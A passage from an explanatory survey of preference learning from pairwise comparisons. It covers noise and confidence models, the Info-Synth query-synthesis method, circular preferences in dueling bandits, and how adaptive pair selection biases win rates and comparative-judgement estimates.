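The noise may also differ between features, since someone comparing two robot movements may notice the speed and overlook the smoothness. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that gives each feature its own consistency setting in each question. The robot sets these values before it asks, so they are still assumptions about what the person will notice.

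Another approach is to let people say they cannot decide, much as the robot studies let them answer "about equal". In simulations for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a system that used such answers learned about as fast with a flexible noise curve as when it knew the correct one. Two other methods learned more slowly with the flexible curve.

### Asking people how sure they are

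Zhang and colleagues measured confidence directly. In each of 40 rounds, a participant felt two vibrations from an Xbox controller, chose one and rated their confidence from 1 ("very unsure") to 5 ("very sure"). The vibrations varied in intensity, rhythm, pulse length and the balance between the controller's two motors. The system converted ratings of 1 to 5 into noise levels of 9.0, 3.35, 1.7, 0.66 and 0.01, respectively.

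Suppose one vibration's reward is 1 higher than the other's. Ignoring a small allowance for other errors, the model predicts that a very unsure person picks the better one 54% of the time, someone who gives the middle rating picks it 72% of the time, and a very sure person practically always picks it. So an unsure answer barely changes the estimates, while a sure one can change them a lot.

The ratings help the system interpret an answer but not choose the question, because nobody knows the person's confidence in advance. The system therefore calculates the information gain with one fixed noise level, so it can still choose pairs that are too close.

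Thirteen people each made 40 comparisons, which took about 13 minutes on average. Each then made four more choices to test the model, which predicted 48 of the 52 correctly (92.3%). The test was fairly easy, though Zhang and colleagues call this accuracy high. Three of the four questions compared the predicted best vibration with the predicted worst or with a middling one, and the fourth compared two very different vibrations with clearly different predicted rewards.

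Participants also adjusted the controls by hand to create their favourite vibration. On average, the model ranked that favourite above 81% of all possible vibrations, compared with 50% for a random vibration. The model had therefore learned something about their preferences, but it still ranked nearly a fifth of the possible vibrations above the favourite.

The study had no group without confidence ratings, so it cannot show how much the ratings helped. The method also assumes "very sure" means the same thing for everyone, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the noise levels for each person.

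### Pairs that are too different

People may also struggle when two options have little in common. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build this idea into their response model. They represent a person's taste as a point among the items, as Canal and colleagues did with foods, and assume that the person's sense of how well an item suits them gets noisier the further the item is from that point. If *p* and *q* are at distances $d_p$ and $d_q$ from the person, the chance of choosing *p* is

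$$s\!\left(\frac{d_q^2 - d_p^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_q^4 + d_p^4}}\right)$$

where *s* is the logistic function and $\sigma_0$ sets the overall noise.

In a simple case, the two items and the person are on a line, with the person one unit from the midpoint between the items. The table shows how often the person picks the nearer item under three noise models, scaled so that they agree in the middle row. The "normalised" model adjusts the noise so that the spacing of the items does not affect how often this happens.

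| Distance from each item to the midpoint | Constant noise | Normalised noise | Confidence-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 88% | 63% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 88% | 63% |

A system designed to get reliable answers chooses items as far apart as possible if it assumes constant noise, but a moderate distance apart if it uses the confidence-aware model.

The researchers' selection rule, *Info-Synth*, constructs such a pair instead of searching a list. It centers the pair on the current best estimate of the person's taste and separates the two items along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. It then searches for the distance between them that makes the answer least noisy. When the system can show only existing items, it shortlists the pairs that most resemble the ideal one and calculates the exact gain only for those.

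In simulations with four-dimensional tastes, Info-Synth located the person's point more accurately than random pairs did. It performed about as well as an older method of constructing pairs when $\sigma_0$ was 0.001, and clearly better when $\sigma_0$ was 0.1. Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the older method was not built for their response model. A second test used one randomly chosen user from a public dataset of Reddit summaries, with 128 features per summary. Using the shortlist was about as accurate as scoring every pair and took much less time. A third test involved tuning a simulated wheeled robot. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in all four settings, although scoring ready-made candidates sometimes did about as well.

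These tests show that Info-Synth is fast and suits its own model of how people answer, but they don't measure whether people answer less reliably about very different items. The food simulations by Canal and colleagues suggested that the exact form of the noise may not matter much.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A set of rewards can't represent circular preferences at any noise level. In the pizza example, diners split two to one on every pair. If the system asks about all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair instead of the true 67%. As answers accumulate, the model's probability concentrates on equal rewards, which would mean diners don't care which pizza they get, and the information gain from every question falls towards zero.

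If the system never asks about pepperoni against Hawaiian, it reaches a different conclusion. Pepperoni beats mushroom and mushroom beats Hawaiian, so the learned rewards rank pepperoni first and predict that it beats Hawaiian 80% of the time, when it actually wins 33%. When preferences are circular, the learned rewards therefore depend on which questions the selection rule chooses.

Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on 64 search rankers. They calculated the chance that a random subset of these rankers has a Condorcet winner, and it was above 0.97 for every subset size. They also drew 100,000 random subsets of each size to see how often the rankers had a complete order, in which each one beats all those below it. This became rare as the subsets grew.

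The two results differ because a single circle of three rules out a complete order, but a Condorcet winner remains even if the options it beats form circles. The number of groups of three that could form a circle rises quickly, from 56 with eight rankers to 4,960 with 32.

This favours RUCB over older methods that need a complete order. The regret bound for one of them, Beat the Mean, includes the seventh power of a number that measures how far preferences depart from a strict form of consistency. That number was 4.85 in the experiment with 16 rankers and 47.3 with 64, so its seventh power rises from about 63,000 to about 530 billion.

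Some of the circles may be estimation errors, because the researchers estimated each probability from 4,000 simulated comparisons. The standard error is about 0.008, which is enough to reverse the result for a nearly even pair. The figure of 0.97 also comes from a single dataset. In their 2015 paper on Copeland winners, Zoghi and colleagues report realistic search settings where the chance of a Condorcet winner falls rapidly as the number of options grows.

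Without a Condorcet winner, RUCB ends up picking its champions at random. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) explains that a version of RMED2 may show only that each option loses to some other. This rules out a Condorcet winner but isn't enough to identify the option that beats the most rivals.

D-TS looks for a Copeland winner, and Wu and Liu's analysis allows for more than one. *MergeDTS* (2018), a paper on comparing large numbers of rankers, includes a test with two Copeland winners that each beat 30 others. One beats the other but loses to a worse ranker. Of the methods the paper considers, only D-TS can solve this kind of problem.

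Information gain with a separate record for each pair can handle circular preferences, because it collects information about every pair without assuming that the results form a consistent ranking. But someone still has to decide afterwards how to define "best".

### Why the win rates can mislead

Even if people answer exactly as the model assumes, the selection rule can distort the results. Suppose a person is indifferent between a new option and the current favourite. The system compares the two twice, drops the new option if it loses both times, and otherwise compares them eight more times. Over many runs, the new option's recorded win rate averages 40%, even though the true rate is 50%. The average is low because in a quarter of the runs the new option loses twice and is dropped with a win rate of zero, while after a lucky start, further comparisons tend to bring the rate back towards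 50%.

Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021), in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, studied how this affects experiments in which students choose between versions of teaching material. They ran 5,000 simulations for each set of conditions, comparing D-TS with random pairs when there were three or five options. They did not let D-TS compare an option with itself, since a real experiment would be unlikely to do so. They set preferences at 50–50, 55–45, 65–35 or 75–25, and applied a chi-squared test to each pair at the 5% level.

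A 55–45 preference takes about 785 answers to detect with 80% probability. The simulations ran for ten times the number of answers that random pairs would need, which for three options is about 23,500. Random pairs still reached 80% probability of detection sooner than D-TS, because D-TS asks mostly about the winner and collects little data on how the other options compare. D-TS also produced more false positives, where the test found a preference although all the options were equally good. But D-TS showed the best option to almost every student and had much lower regret. It also had lower power and lower regret in simulations based on Microsoft's search rankers.

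Saxena and colleagues suggest shifting between D-TS and random pairs as the experiment goes on, but leave this to future work. A simple version would set aside some questions for random pairs and run the tests only on those. With three options and 10,000 questions, setting aside a quarter would give each pair about 833 random comparisons, just enough to detect a 55–45 preference.

The same problem affects estimated rewards. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Bramley and Vitello in which examiners compared 150 school English essays. One group judged pairs chosen by an adaptive scheme, which moved gradually from random pairs to the most informative ones, with about 14 judgments per essay. Another group judged random pairs, with about 13 judgments per essay. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated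 rewards under several estimation methods. The last column combines all the data, including an extra round-robin among 20 of the essays.

| Method of estimation | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Common correction | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Alternative correction, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Alternative correction, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

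An essay one standard deviation better than another would win 99% of the time if the standard deviation were 4.65, but 82% of the time if it were 1.52. The adaptive scheme made the essays look far more different than they were and inflated the usual measure of the assessment's reliability.

The exaggeration arises because one essay has to win even when two equally strong essays are compared, and beating a strong essay raises the winner's estimate more than beating a weak one. The scheme then pairs the winner with other highly rated essays, so a few lucky wins can push its estimate far too high.

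A Bayesian system is partly protected. The probability of the whole record splits into two factors:

$$\prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}} \;\times\; \prod_t P(\text{pair } t \mid \text{earlier answers})$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times *i* beat *j*. The second factor does not depend on the rewards, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The same answers lead to the same posterior whichever rule chose the pairs, but an adaptive rule makes extreme sets of answers more likely, so the estimates rely more heavily on a sensible prior.

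Like a prior, both corrections in the table pull extreme estimates towards the middle. The common correction depends on the essay's own win rate. Under an adaptive scheme, a strong essay is compared with other strong essays and wins only about half the time, so the correction nearly vanishes when it is most needed. The alternative depends on the essay's expected win rate against all the others, as if it had won and lost an extra α comparisons spread among them. It works much better for adaptive pairs, but α = 0.5 shrinks the estimates from random pairs too far.

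Hamilton and Tawn also propose a *bootstrap* correction, which uses simulated assessments to estimate and remove the bias. In their simulations with 100 items, it removed most of the bias. They could not apply it to the essays because the details of the rule that chose the pairs were no longer available.
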